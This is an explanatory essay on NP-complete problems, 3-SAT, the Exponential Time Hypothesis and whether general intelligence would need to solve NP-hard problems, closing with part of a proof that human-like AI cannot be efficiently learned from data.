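# Can reinforcement learning and more computing power solve NP-complete problems?

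## What NP-complete problems are, and what it means to solve one

NP-complete problems are a large family of yes-or-no problems, including many versions of routing, timetabling, packing and circuit design. When the answer is yes, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that finds the answer quickly for every input, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A fast general method for any one of these problems would yield a fast method for all the others.

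NP-complete problems come up in debates about artificial intelligence because they are common in planning, design and mathematical proof. Some writers conclude that a machine with general intelligence would have to solve them, and that such a machine is therefore far off or impossible. Others reply that people don't solve them either, and that a machine can be useful without doing so. Both sides rely on the word "solve", which has an exact meaning in complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory problems require) and several looser meanings elsewhere.

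### Checking and searching

The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, and each clause is an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Every variable is either true or false. The question is whether some setting of the variables makes all the clauses hold at once. Here is an instance with four variables and six clauses:

1. a or b or c
2. (not a) or b or d
3. (not b) or c or d
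4. a or (not c) or (not d)
5. (not a) or (not b) or (not d)
6. a or (not c) or d

Checking a proposed setting is quick. If all four variables are true, clause 5 fails. If instead b and d are true and a and c are false, clause 1 holds because b is true, clauses 2 and 5 because a is false, clause 3 because d is true, and clauses 4 and 6 because c is false. That took one look at each clause, so a formula with 6,000 clauses would take 6,000 looks.

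Finding a setting that satisfies the formula can be much harder than checking one. Four variables have 16 possible settings, and each additional variable doubles the number. In this formula, each clause rules out two of the 16 (clause 1 excludes the two in which a, b and c are all false), and no two clauses exclude the same setting, so four remain. A person could find one of these by guessing values instead of listing all 16. Guessing that a is true satisfies clauses 1, 4 and 6. If the next guess is that b is false, clause 2 forces d to be true, and the remaining clauses then hold whether c is true or false. These guesses succeed, but on a harder formula guesses lead to contradictions, the searcher has to back up and guess again, and the number of guesses can grow exponentially.

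A "no" answer is harder to prove than a "yes". If we add the clauses "(not a) or b or (not d)", "a or (not b) or (not d)" and "(not a) or (not b) or d" to the list, no setting satisfies every clause. We can prove this by checking all 16 settings. A formula with 100 variables has too many settings to check, and nobody knows a kind of proof for "no" that stays short for every formula.

Vassilevska Williams, in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity*, puts the cost of trying every setting at about 2^n times mn steps, for n variables and m clauses. The factor mn does little harm. The factor 2^n does nearly all of it, as a comparison with n^3 makes plain:

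| n | n^3 | 2^n | Time for 2^n steps at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

At the same speed n^3 steps take a thousandth of a second or less in every row.

The main distinction in complexity theory is between these two kinds of growth. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a program can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) 3-SAT is in NP because a setting that makes every clause hold is such a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a program that can compute the answer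 in polynomial time can check it without a proof. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Both definitions use worst-case time, the longest an algorithm takes on any input of a given size.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential time is an imperfect guide to which algorithms are fast in practice. Scott Aaronson concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be far faster than one taking n^10,000. The polynomial algorithm would take fewer steps only once n passed about 30 trillion. Aaronson defends the distinction mainly on experience. Polynomial time has so often gone with "efficient in practice", and exponential time with "inefficient", that theorists became comfortable equating them. The distinction is also convenient, because a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time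 subroutine is still polynomial, and the details of the computer rarely matter.

The question was linked to machine intelligence before it had a name. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can search through all the strings up to that length, but Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ended. Gödel saw no easy way to rule out a much faster method. He wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to n or n squared, machines could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms.

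### Reductions, and why one problem can stand for all

A reduction is a fast translation from one problem into another that keeps the yes-or-no answer the same. For example, the formula above can be translated into a problem about points and lines. Each of its six clauses gets three points, one for each term, which makes 18 points. A line joins any two points that come from the same clause or whose terms contradict each other, such as "a" and "not a". The problem is whether one can pick six points with no line between any two of them. Such a pick takes one term from every clause and contains no contradictions, so making those terms true makes the whole formula true. Conversely, any setting that makes the formula true makes at least one term true in each clause, and choosing one true term per clause gives a valid pick.

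The point-picking problem is called independent set. It is also a scheduling problem if the points are jobs and the lines connect jobs that clash. A fast program for independent set would also give us a fast program for 3-SAT, because we could translate the formula into points and lines, run the program, and read off the answer.

In 1971 Stephen Cook of the University of Toronto proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, the version of 3-SAT without a limit on clause length. Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result in the Soviet Union at about the same time, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. The reduction turns the checker into a formula. A checker is a program that runs for a limited number of steps, so one can write clauses that describe its memory at each step and force each step to follow from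 the one before. Free variables represent the unknown proof, so some setting of the variables satisfies the formula exactly when some proof would make the checker accept. Long clauses can then be split to fit 3-SAT by adding new variables. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or e" together with "(not e) or c or d".

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP. The term NP-hard covers optimisation problems whose answers are more than yes or no, such as finding the shortest route that visits a set of cities.

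Some problems in NP seem hard but are not known to be NP-complete, and factoring is the best-known example. MIT Technology Review describes a challenge to factor a very large number into two 97-digit primes, which took 80 processors five months, though a computer can multiply the primes almost instantly. Nobody has reduced 3-SAT to factoring, and a fast factoring algorithm would have no known consequences for NP-complete problems.

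### Four meanings of "solve"

When people say that someone has solved, or could solve, an NP-complete problem or its optimisation version, they may mean any of the following:

- a polynomial-time algorithm that gives the right answer on every input
- an exact answer to one instance
- a provably near-optimal answer, that is, an answer with a proven limit on how far it can be from the best
- a good answer on typical inputs, without a guarantee

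The P versus NP question concerns only the polynomial-time algorithm for every input.

A round trip through Sweden, recounted in Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, illustrates the other three. On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places with a length of 855,597 units. At that point it was only a good answer. By June researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of 1%. On May 20, 2004, the researchers raised their lower bound to 855,597, which proved that the same tour was an exact answer. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine, and there was still no polynomial-time algorithm for maps in general.

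Solving a single instance, however large, has no bearing on whether P equals NP, because a trivial program can print the stored answer to that instance. Success on typical inputs has no bearing either, since NP-complete problems have plenty of easy instances. Programs for satisfiability often quickly solve the formulas that come up in industry, although Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that some practical formulas still take these programs exponential time.

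Conversely, a proof that P = NP might not help anyone plan deliveries. The polynomial might have an enormous exponent, or the proof might show that an algorithm exists without providing it. Donald Knuth has complained that people overlook this second possibility, which has already occurred with other problems. For certain families of graphs (networks of points and lines), mathematicians have proved that a polynomial-time test for whether a graph belongs to the family exists, but in all but a few cases nobody knows how to write the test down.

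In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow distinguishes P versus NP as a formal mathematical question from the looser idea that whatever we can verify efficiently we can also compute efficiently. In the looser sense, he thinks AI and other advances have already brought most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Someone who says that AI "is solving NP-complete problems" may therefore be right in the looser sense but have no evidence about the formal question.

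### How close a guaranteed answer can come

When the exact optimum takes too long to find, an answer within, say, 1% of it may be enough. Fast programs can guarantee this for some NP-hard problems but, unless P = NP, not for others.

The knapsack problem is one of the easier ones to approximate. Given items with weights and values, and a bag with a weight limit, the task is to find the most valuable load that fits. An exact method builds a table of the smallest weight that achieves each possible total value. The table is short when the values are small whole numbers, but far too long when they have thirty digits. An approximate method shortens it by rounding the values. It discards any item too heavy for the bag, then rounds each remaining value down to a multiple of V/(100n), where n is the number of items left and V is the highest value among them. Each item loses less than V/(100n), so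 a whole load loses at most V/100. Since the best load is worth at least V, the loss is at most 1%. The table now has at most about 100n^2 entries for each item, and filling it takes about 100n^3 steps. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1%, the method uses 1,000 instead of 100 throughout.

The travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances is at the other extreme, because unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee a tour within any fixed factor of the shortest length. Suppose a fast program could guarantee a tour at most 1,000 times as long as the shortest one. We could use it to solve an NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a round trip can visit each of n cities exactly once when roads join only some pairs of cities. We would give the program the same cities, with distance 1 between two cities joined by a road and distance 1,000n + 1 between any other two. If a round trip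 by road exists, the shortest tour has length n, so the program must return a tour no longer than 1,000n. If no such trip exists, every tour must join at least one pair of cities that has no road, so every tour is longer than 1,000n. The length of the program's tour therefore shows whether the trip exists. The same argument works for any other fixed factor.

The argument depends on distances where a direct trip can be much longer than a detour. On ordinary maps, where the direct way is never longer, fast algorithms guarantee a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. A dispatcher therefore can't tell much about how good a route he can find in the time available just from knowing that the problem is NP-hard.

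### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some algorithms solve 3-SAT faster than exhaustive search. Vassilevska Williams and Williams work through a series of them in notes for a course at MIT. The simplest uses the fact that a clause with three variables rules out one of the eight ways to set them. A program that branches over the remaining seven, clause by clause, needs about 7^(n/3) steps, or roughly 1.91^n.

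Uwe Schöning's random walk is a much better method. It starts from a random setting and, as long as some clause fails, picks a failed clause and flips one of its variables at random. If the formula has a solution, at least one of the three variables in the failed clause differs from its value in that solution, so each flip has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the setting closer to it. After 3n flips without success, the method restarts from a new random setting. About (4/3)^n restarts, times a small polynomial factor, are enough to find a solution with near certainty if there is one. When clauses have only two variables, each flip has at least an even chance of bringing the setting closer, and a single walk of about n^2 flips (up to a constant factor) will probably succeed. This problem, 2-SAT, is in P. With three variables per clause, the chance can be as low as one in three, and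 the method takes exponential time.

At n = 100, (4/3)^n is about 3 × 10^12, far less than 2^n, which is about 10^30. But (4/3)^n still grows exponentially.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward in 1999, is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. If ETH is true, better algorithms might lower the base of the exponential from 1.33 to 1.1 or 1.01, but not below some fixed number greater than 1. 3-SAT would then have no subexponential algorithm, meaning one that runs in time 2^(o(n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n.

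ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, then 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it might still have one that takes 2^(√n) steps. That function stays below n^3 until n is about 850, but it eventually outgrows every polynomial. ETH rules out both kinds of algorithm, so it implies P ≠ NP, but refuting ETH would not by itself settle P versus NP. Under a still stronger hypothesis, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time required approaches the 2^n of exhaustive search as clauses get longer.

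Some NP-complete problems can be solved in running times like 2^(√n). For example, independent set remains NP-complete when the points and lines can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossings, but a long-known algorithm solves that version in 2^(c√n) time, where c is a constant. This is compatible with ETH because the known translation from 3-SAT to the flat version can square the size of the input. The square root of the new size is then the original size, so solving 3-SAT this way would still take exponential time. NP-completeness alone doesn't distinguish between such running times, because it only separates problems by whether they have polynomial-time algorithms. According to the abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study lecture *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, ETH and its strong version can provide evidence that some NP-complete problems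 are strictly harder than others.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced 3-SAT algorithms that would refute ETH if correct. Independent experts were still examining them in late November.

### What experts believed before autumn 2026

The P versus NP problem is still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a resolution, still listed it as unsolved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review.

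William Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled computer scientists three times on whether P = NP. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, report that 61% of 100 respondents chose P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% of 152 in 2012 and 88% of 124 in 2019. Nearly all of the rise comes from the disappearance of undecided respondents, who were 22% in the first poll, rather than from growing conviction. The third poll used an online form that left little room for "don't know". Among respondents who took a side, the share for P ≠ NP was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among those Gasarch knew to have thought seriously about the problem, 99% chose P ≠ NP in 2019.

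The respondents agreed much less about whether a proof of P = NP would have a big effect on practical computing; 58% said yes and 42% said no.

Individual estimates vary more than the 99% suggests. Aaronson told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that he would give P = NP a 2 to 3% chance. Ryan Williams, a leading researcher on satisfiability algorithms, has put it at 20%, which Fortnow called nearly 20 points too high in a 2018 post on Computational Complexity. Part of the case for taking P = NP seriously is that theorists keep finding new algorithms and seldom prove that none exists. Fortnow replies that a new algorithm only has to be exhibited, whereas an impossibility proof has to cover infinitely many algorithms, so we should expect few such proofs whether or not P = NP. That seems right, but it only removes an argument for P = NP and adds none against it. The case against P = NP rests mostly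 on the long failure to find a fast algorithm and a feeling that finding a solution must be harder than checking one. Aaronson compares P = NP to a world in which anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could also compose one.

Opinion on ETH is harder to measure, because Gasarch's 2019 poll had no question about it. One respondent, Paul Beame, proposed adding one, and thought it plausible that P ≠ NP holds while the strong version of ETH fails. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that Williams had long doubted ETH itself and felt vindicated by the October announcements. Paturi, who had helped formulate ETH, was surprised.

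### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions or answers. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human judges or from a second model that imitates them. A verifiable reward comes instead from a program that checks the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a result with the known solution. Every problem in NP has such a program, because a fast checker for yes answers is part of the definition. For 3-SAT, the reward can be 1 if the proposed setting makes every clause hold and 0 otherwise, and a trainer can generate any number of formulas without knowing the answer to any of them. The checker is less useful when the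 answer is no, since a thousand failed attempts do not show that a formula has no solution. For optimisation problems, a program can add up the lengths of two tours and reward the shorter one, but when Helsgaun found his route through Sweden, no quick check could have shown that it was the shortest possible.

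## The view that general intelligence would have to solve NP-complete problems

People usually call an AI system generally intelligent if it can do most intellectual work about as well as they can. The argument that NP-completeness stands in the way of such a system runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence can draw inferences from evidence, make plans and prove statements in any domain.
2. Inference, planning and proof are NP-hard or harder in general.
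3. No efficient algorithm, meaning one that runs in polynomial time, solves an NP-hard problem.
4. Therefore no efficient program is a general intelligence, and an inefficient one would need more time or memory than anyone will ever have.

The third premise assumes that P ≠ NP, which most experts believe. A lower bound on running time applies to every algorithm, including rules of thumb and trained neural networks. Faster hardware helps little, because if a problem takes 2^n steps for n variables, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. A defender of the argument will say that the designer can't restrict the program to easy inputs either, because that would make it narrow AI rather than general intelligence.

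The second premise, as it applies to finding proofs, goes back to Gödel's letter. Aaronson points out that asking whether a method can find proofs of n symbols in time bounded by a fixed power of n is the same as asking whether P = NP. The results for inference and planning are less well known.

### Inference from evidence

A Bayesian network is a standard way to represent uncertain knowledge. It consists of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows pointing to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Inference means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others, such as the probability of pneumonia given a fever and a clear X-ray.

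Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. The reason, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, is that a network can encode a satisfiability problem. Course notes from the University of Illinois build such a network for a small 3-SAT formula, and the same construction works for the six-clause formula in a, b, c and d above. Each of the four variables is a fair coin flip. Each clause becomes a node that is true with probability 1 if at least one of its terms is true, and with probability 0 otherwise. Further nodes join the clauses two at a time with "and", until one last node is true exactly when the whole formula is. (A single "and" node with all the clauses as parents would need a table with 64 rows here, and with 2^6,000 rows for 6,000 clauses.)

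Four of the 16 settings satisfy the formula, so the last node is true with probability 1/4. If we add the three clauses that make the formula unsatisfiable, the probability falls to 0. A program that computes this probability therefore decides 3-SAT. It also counts the solutions, which theorists believe is much harder than finding one.

Huggins reports that Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference, which computes only rough probabilities, is NP-hard too. Suppose that a fast program could always estimate a probability to within 0.4. We use it to estimate the probability that a is true, given that the whole formula is true. If the estimate is above 0.5, the real probability is above 0.1, so some solution has a true, and we fix a as true. Otherwise the real probability is at most 0.9, so some solution has a false, and we fix a as false. In our formula, three of the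 four solutions have a true, so the real probability is 0.75. The program may return anything from 0.35 to 1, and either choice for a leaves at least one solution. We then do the same for b, given our choice for a, and continue through the variables. If the formula has a solution, we find one after n estimates. If it has none, the setting we end up with fails the check. A fast randomised program can't produce such estimates either, unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms, which theorists also doubt.

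I think this is the best evidence for the second premise, because it rules out the reply that an approximate answer will do. But it concerns arbitrary networks, and many networks are easier. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag describe the best-known easy kind, networks with small treewidth, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010). Treewidth is roughly how far a network's graph is from being a tree. The standard method's running time is exponential in the treewidth but proportional to the size of the network, so engineers try to give each variable few parents. The paper also proves that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks runs in polynomial time on those with large treewidth. We could no longer rely on that theorem if the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 turn out to be correct,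 but Cooper's result assumes only that P ≠ NP.

Networks without extreme probabilities are also easier. According to Huggins, Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomised approximation method for them. In the network for our formula, the probabilities of the clause nodes and the "and" nodes are either 0 or 1, depending on their parents. If these probabilities stayed between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the parents' values, the network would meet the method's condition. Many medical symptoms probably stay within such limits, but a general intelligence would also have to reason about the rules of games and the steps of computer programs, which don't.

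### Planning with partial information

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state with certain probabilities. A policy specifies which action to take in each situation. If the planner always sees the current state, the best action depends only on that state and the number of steps left. With 1,000 states and 50 steps, the best policy fits in a table of 50,000 entries, which a program can fill in by working backwards from the last step. This takes polynomial time in the number of states, but a system with just 30 on-off switches has about a billion states.

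The problem becomes harder when the planner sees only signs of the state, as a doctor sees symptoms and test results. The best action may then depend on everything the planner has observed so far. If each step brings one of two possible observations, 50 steps allow about 10^15 histories. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that finding the best policy over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete under these conditions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains all of NP, and theorists believe that it is larger. The problem is easier, though still NP-complete, when the planner observes nothing, because the plan is then a list of actions and a program can quickly compute the expected reward of any given list.

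Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no way to carry out an optimal policy with polynomial time and memory during the task. A defender of the argument can count training as computation done beforehand and conclude that no amount of it would yield a fast, compact program that acts optimally in every such process. Finding the best policy among only those with a short description is also hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this problem is among the hardest in a class between NP and PSPACE.

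The problem becomes undecidable when the number of steps has no limit. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine in every case whether a policy reaching a given level of reward exists.

This last result should also worry the defender. People often plan with partial information and no fixed end date. If planning in the sense of the first premise meant solving this problem, no algorithm could plan, and either people could do something no algorithm can or they would not be planning.

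### People as a counterexample

The argument's premises are not specific to electronic computers. If brains work by computation, the argument also rules out efficient human intelligence, yet people are intelligent and have brains of modest size. A defender has to explain why the argument applies to machines but not to people. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises this kind of objection.

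Aaronson argues that anyone who thinks no machine could pass the Turing test must claim that running a program that passes, or finding one, would take an astronomical amount of resources. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a person or a program. Suppose that no judge ever needs more than 10^20 bits of conversation. Then a table could list every possible conversation up to that length, together with what a particular person would reply next. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a program that passes the test exists in the mathematical sense. One could instead concede that a machine could pass every test and deny that it would have a mind, but that is a different debate. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for an astronomical lower bound on those resources, and he sees little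 hope of proving one when theorists can't even prove P ≠ NP.

### The claim that people solve NP-complete problems

If people could solve NP-complete problems efficiently and computers could not, that would explain why people are intelligent and why programs can't imitate them. Eric Holloway proposes a test of this idea in Mind Matters' *What's Hard for Computers Is Easy for Humans*. The test is to find an NP-complete problem that people routinely solve with ease, then choose a size at which a computer could not finish within the lifetime of the universe. If people still succeed, Holloway sees three possible explanations: the chosen cases were unusually easy, the human mind has access to a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, or the mind is not physical. He would rule out easy cases by picking problems at random and running many tests. If no such problem turns up, he says, the mind is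 probably reducible to a computer program.

The article proposes this test but reports no result, and the details need correcting. Holloway gives 266 true-or-false variables as an impossible size, arguing that a solver would have to check more settings than there are particles in the universe. There are about 10^80 settings, but solvers don't check them all, and programs often solve industrial formulas with many more variables. Choosing formulas at random doesn't guarantee hard cases either. A random 3-SAT formula with few clauses usually has many solutions that are easy to find, while a solver tends to reach contradictions early in one with a great many clauses. Holloway also names chess and Go as NP-complete games in which people might always win on a somewhat larger board. Theorists believe both games are harder than NP-complete problems on boards of unlimited size, but that doesn't suggest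 that people would handle them better than computers.

Aaronson agrees that if people could solve arbitrary instances of NP-complete problems in polynomial time, that would be excellent evidence that no efficient program can simulate them. But he sees no reason to believe they can, and excellent reasons to believe they can't. Factoring is in NP, so anyone with this ability should be able to factor enormous numbers, but computers are much better at that than people. When complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that all experience suggests it is at least as hard for people as for computers. Aaronson even doubts that unaided people can efficiently solve everything in P. Testing whether a large number is prime is in P, but a person would need pencil and paper to do it, and if those are allowed, it is unclear why a computer shouldn't be.

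He leaves two possibilities open. One is that people excel at tasks unrelated to NP-complete problems, such as writing poetry. But then no polynomial-time program could even recognise great poetry, because if one could, the task of composing it would be in NP.

The other possibility is that people are better at special cases of NP-complete problems that have some higher-level structure. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons don't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. Written as a satisfiability formula, this takes about a million variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Standard solvers try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps, while a person sees at once that there are too many pigeons. This is a weakness of those solvers, but a program that counts pigeons and holes can solve the problem easily,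 so the example doesn't show that people have an advantage over programs in general. Aaronson argues that those who claim such an advantage must define "higher-level patterns" and explain why no polynomial-time program, however sophisticated, could detect them. He suggested that people might keep an advantage in proving famous theorems or designing faster algorithms. Algorithm design will be a weaker example if the 3-SAT algorithms that AI models produced in October 2026 turn out to be correct.

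### The claim that a general intelligence is too hard to find

The other explanation for human intelligence is that general intelligence takes little computation to run but an extremely large amount to find. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested this to Aaronson. The brain would then be an ordinary efficient computer, but people might never be able to write its program.

An online debate in 2015 produced a fuller case for this idea, starting from an analogy with complete problems. A fast algorithm for any one NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, and probably none exists. Similarly, no program can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. Perhaps, then, mathematics does not allow "magic wands" that solve everything at once. A general AI would be such a wand, because one could give it any problem.

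The analogy is loose. Critics in the debate pointed out that people can't magically solve every problem, and a human-level AI wouldn't have to either. A more specific comparison is with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full. Limiting each program to T steps makes it computable, but the calculation takes on the order of T × 2^T steps, or about 10^32 for T = 100. Under certain assumptions, a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would make this limited version feasible.

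The proponent then argued that if every program could be scored for intelligence, building a general AI would be an optimisation problem. He conjectured that solving it takes time exponential in the length of the program, which would mean that evolution was extremely lucky. In an infinite universe, he reasoned, even very improbable events happen somewhere, and observers exist only where intelligence evolved. Engineers can't count on such luck, so in his view they would have to copy the brain. The Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof that no efficient method can learn human-like behaviour from data, concerns a similar idea.

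The proponent exempted narrow AI, such as chess programs and object recognition, because these systems don't approximate Solomonoff induction and can't take on arbitrary problems. A critic asked what special property human thinking has that such systems lack. The proponent answered that people find patterns and solve problems across a very wide range of domains, while narrow AI fails at creative work such as proving theorems. That distinction was easier to draw in 2015 than it is now that language models write proofs, computer programs and plans. Developers found these models without any exponential search, and the models are hard to exempt as narrow AI.

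Critics also objected that NP-hardness concerns the worst case, whereas an AI's success depends on the difficulty of the problems it typically meets. The proponent answered that complexity theory also has an average-case version of NP-completeness. This is true, but that theory starts from a specified distribution of inputs, and nobody knows how to specify the distribution of problems an AI would meet in the world.

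Critics also objected to the definition of intelligence. A good cipher can turn a short key into a long string of digits that no efficient program can predict without the key. Because a short program generates the string, a measure based on Solomonoff induction treats predicting it as an easy problem that a smart AI ought to solve. The proponent compared this to an exam with a few impossible questions, which lower everyone's score but leave the ranking unchanged. That seems right as a defence of the measure, but it helps the critics more, because it means a program can come top without answering the impossible questions.

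### Where the argument needs "every instance" or "optimal"

The numbered argument goes wrong at the words "in any domain", which can mean that a general intelligence handles some problems of every kind or every problem of every kind. People meet the first description, but the theorems about inference and planning apply only to the second. Because of Dagum and Luby's result, the argument about inference doesn't need "optimal", but it still needs "every instance". A program could fail on networks that encode hard formulas and still diagnose as well as a doctor. The argument about planning needs both "optimal" and "every instance", because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's theorem is about optimal policies in every process. Proof search, as Gödel described it, requires a machine that finds a proof of n symbols whenever one exists, which mathematicians often fail to do.

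Holloway's version of the argument goes from games and puzzles that people enjoy to a mind that no program can match. That step requires people to be able to solve "every instance" of these games and puzzles. People solve puzzles of the size printed in newspapers and play Go well enough to beat other people, but the conclusion requires them to solve randomly chosen cases at sizes where every algorithm fails.

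The 2015 version of the argument relies on optimality when it moves from the best program of a given length to a program as intelligent as a person. Even if finding the best program takes exponential time, a much less intelligent one might be enough. How hard it is to get close to the optimum also varies greatly between NP-hard problems, as the knapsack and travelling salesman problems show. The proponent granted that nobody needs the best program, and treated the conjecture as a reason for pessimism rather than a proof.

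A defender of this view could instead say that a general intelligence only has to do well enough on the problems people handle. That is a reasonable definition, but the theorems of Cooper and of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis don't show that this task is hard.

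## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The theorems about inference and planning don't establish how hard it is to do roughly what people do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues address that question. They define a task in which a machine must learn human-like behaviour from examples, and offer a formal proof that the task is intractable even with a very low standard for success. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, a fictional engineer trying to build a human-level AI.

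The authors are mostly cognitive scientists, and they accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, which implies that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. They reject the claim that machine learning is bound to produce one soon. They argue that anyone who calls success inevitable needs an efficient procedure that provably finds such a program, and that the theorem shows there isn't one.

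They also conclude that any AI built within the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind, or even a single broad capacity such as language or reasoning. They call systems that look human-like, including existing ones, "decoys". They say that engineers cannot keep these systems' errors small and that rigorous tests will expose them. They argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help either, because if engineers could efficiently model each capacity and efficiently join the models, they could efficiently model the whole, which the theorem rules out.

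### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The examples contain no errors or bias, every present or future learning method is available free of charge, and a good enough program is certain to exist. The authors reason that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard. They call the idealized task AI-by-Learning and state it as follows.

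*Given:* a whole number K and a way of sampling from a distribution D.

*Task:* find a program L_A, of length at most K, for an algorithm A that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), where s is a random situation from D_n.

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, so n measures how much detail a situation contains.
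- b is a behaviour, written as a string of m bits, and B is the set of all 2^m behaviours.
- D is the source of the examples. Each example is a pair (s, b), a situation and something a person did in it. D_n is the version of D with situations of n bits.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that people may display in situation s. It never includes all of B.
- A is the algorithm that picks a behaviour for each situation, and L_A is its program text. The programming language must at least be able to express simple neural networks.
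- K is the limit on the length of the program, which stands for the memory Dr. Ingenia has available.
- |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked blindly is human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat blind picking.
- δ(n) is the probability, over the random choice of examples, that the learning method finds such an A at all.

ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be non-negligible, which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, 64 of them are human-like in any given situation, and each situation has 100 bits. Picking a behaviour at random succeeds 6.25% of the time. If both functions are 1/n, Dr. Ingenia needs a program that succeeds 7.25% of the time, and the learning method is allowed to fail to find such a program 99 times out of 100.

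### The proof

The proof is a reduction, like the translation of 3-SAT into points and lines. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the input is a number k and a supply of random pairs (x, y). Each x is a string of n bits and each y is a single bit. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- Perfect: some efficient program of at most k bits computes y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of at most k bits, however slow, gets y right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n).

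The task is to determine which case holds. In the Chance case, the permitted advantage over guessing is tiny. With δ = 1/2, it is about 0.1 percentage points for n = 100 and 1/2^100 for n = 10,000.

If someone had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, we could give it the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each x as a situation, each y as a behaviour and K equal to k. We would run the method many times and test every program it produced on fresh pairs. In the Perfect case, at least one program would very probably be right noticeably more than half the time, whereas in the Chance case none could be. For example, if one run in 100 produces a program that is right 51% of the time, the chance that 1,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000, and a million fresh pairs are enough to tell 51% from 50.1%. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give us one for Perfect-vs-Chance.

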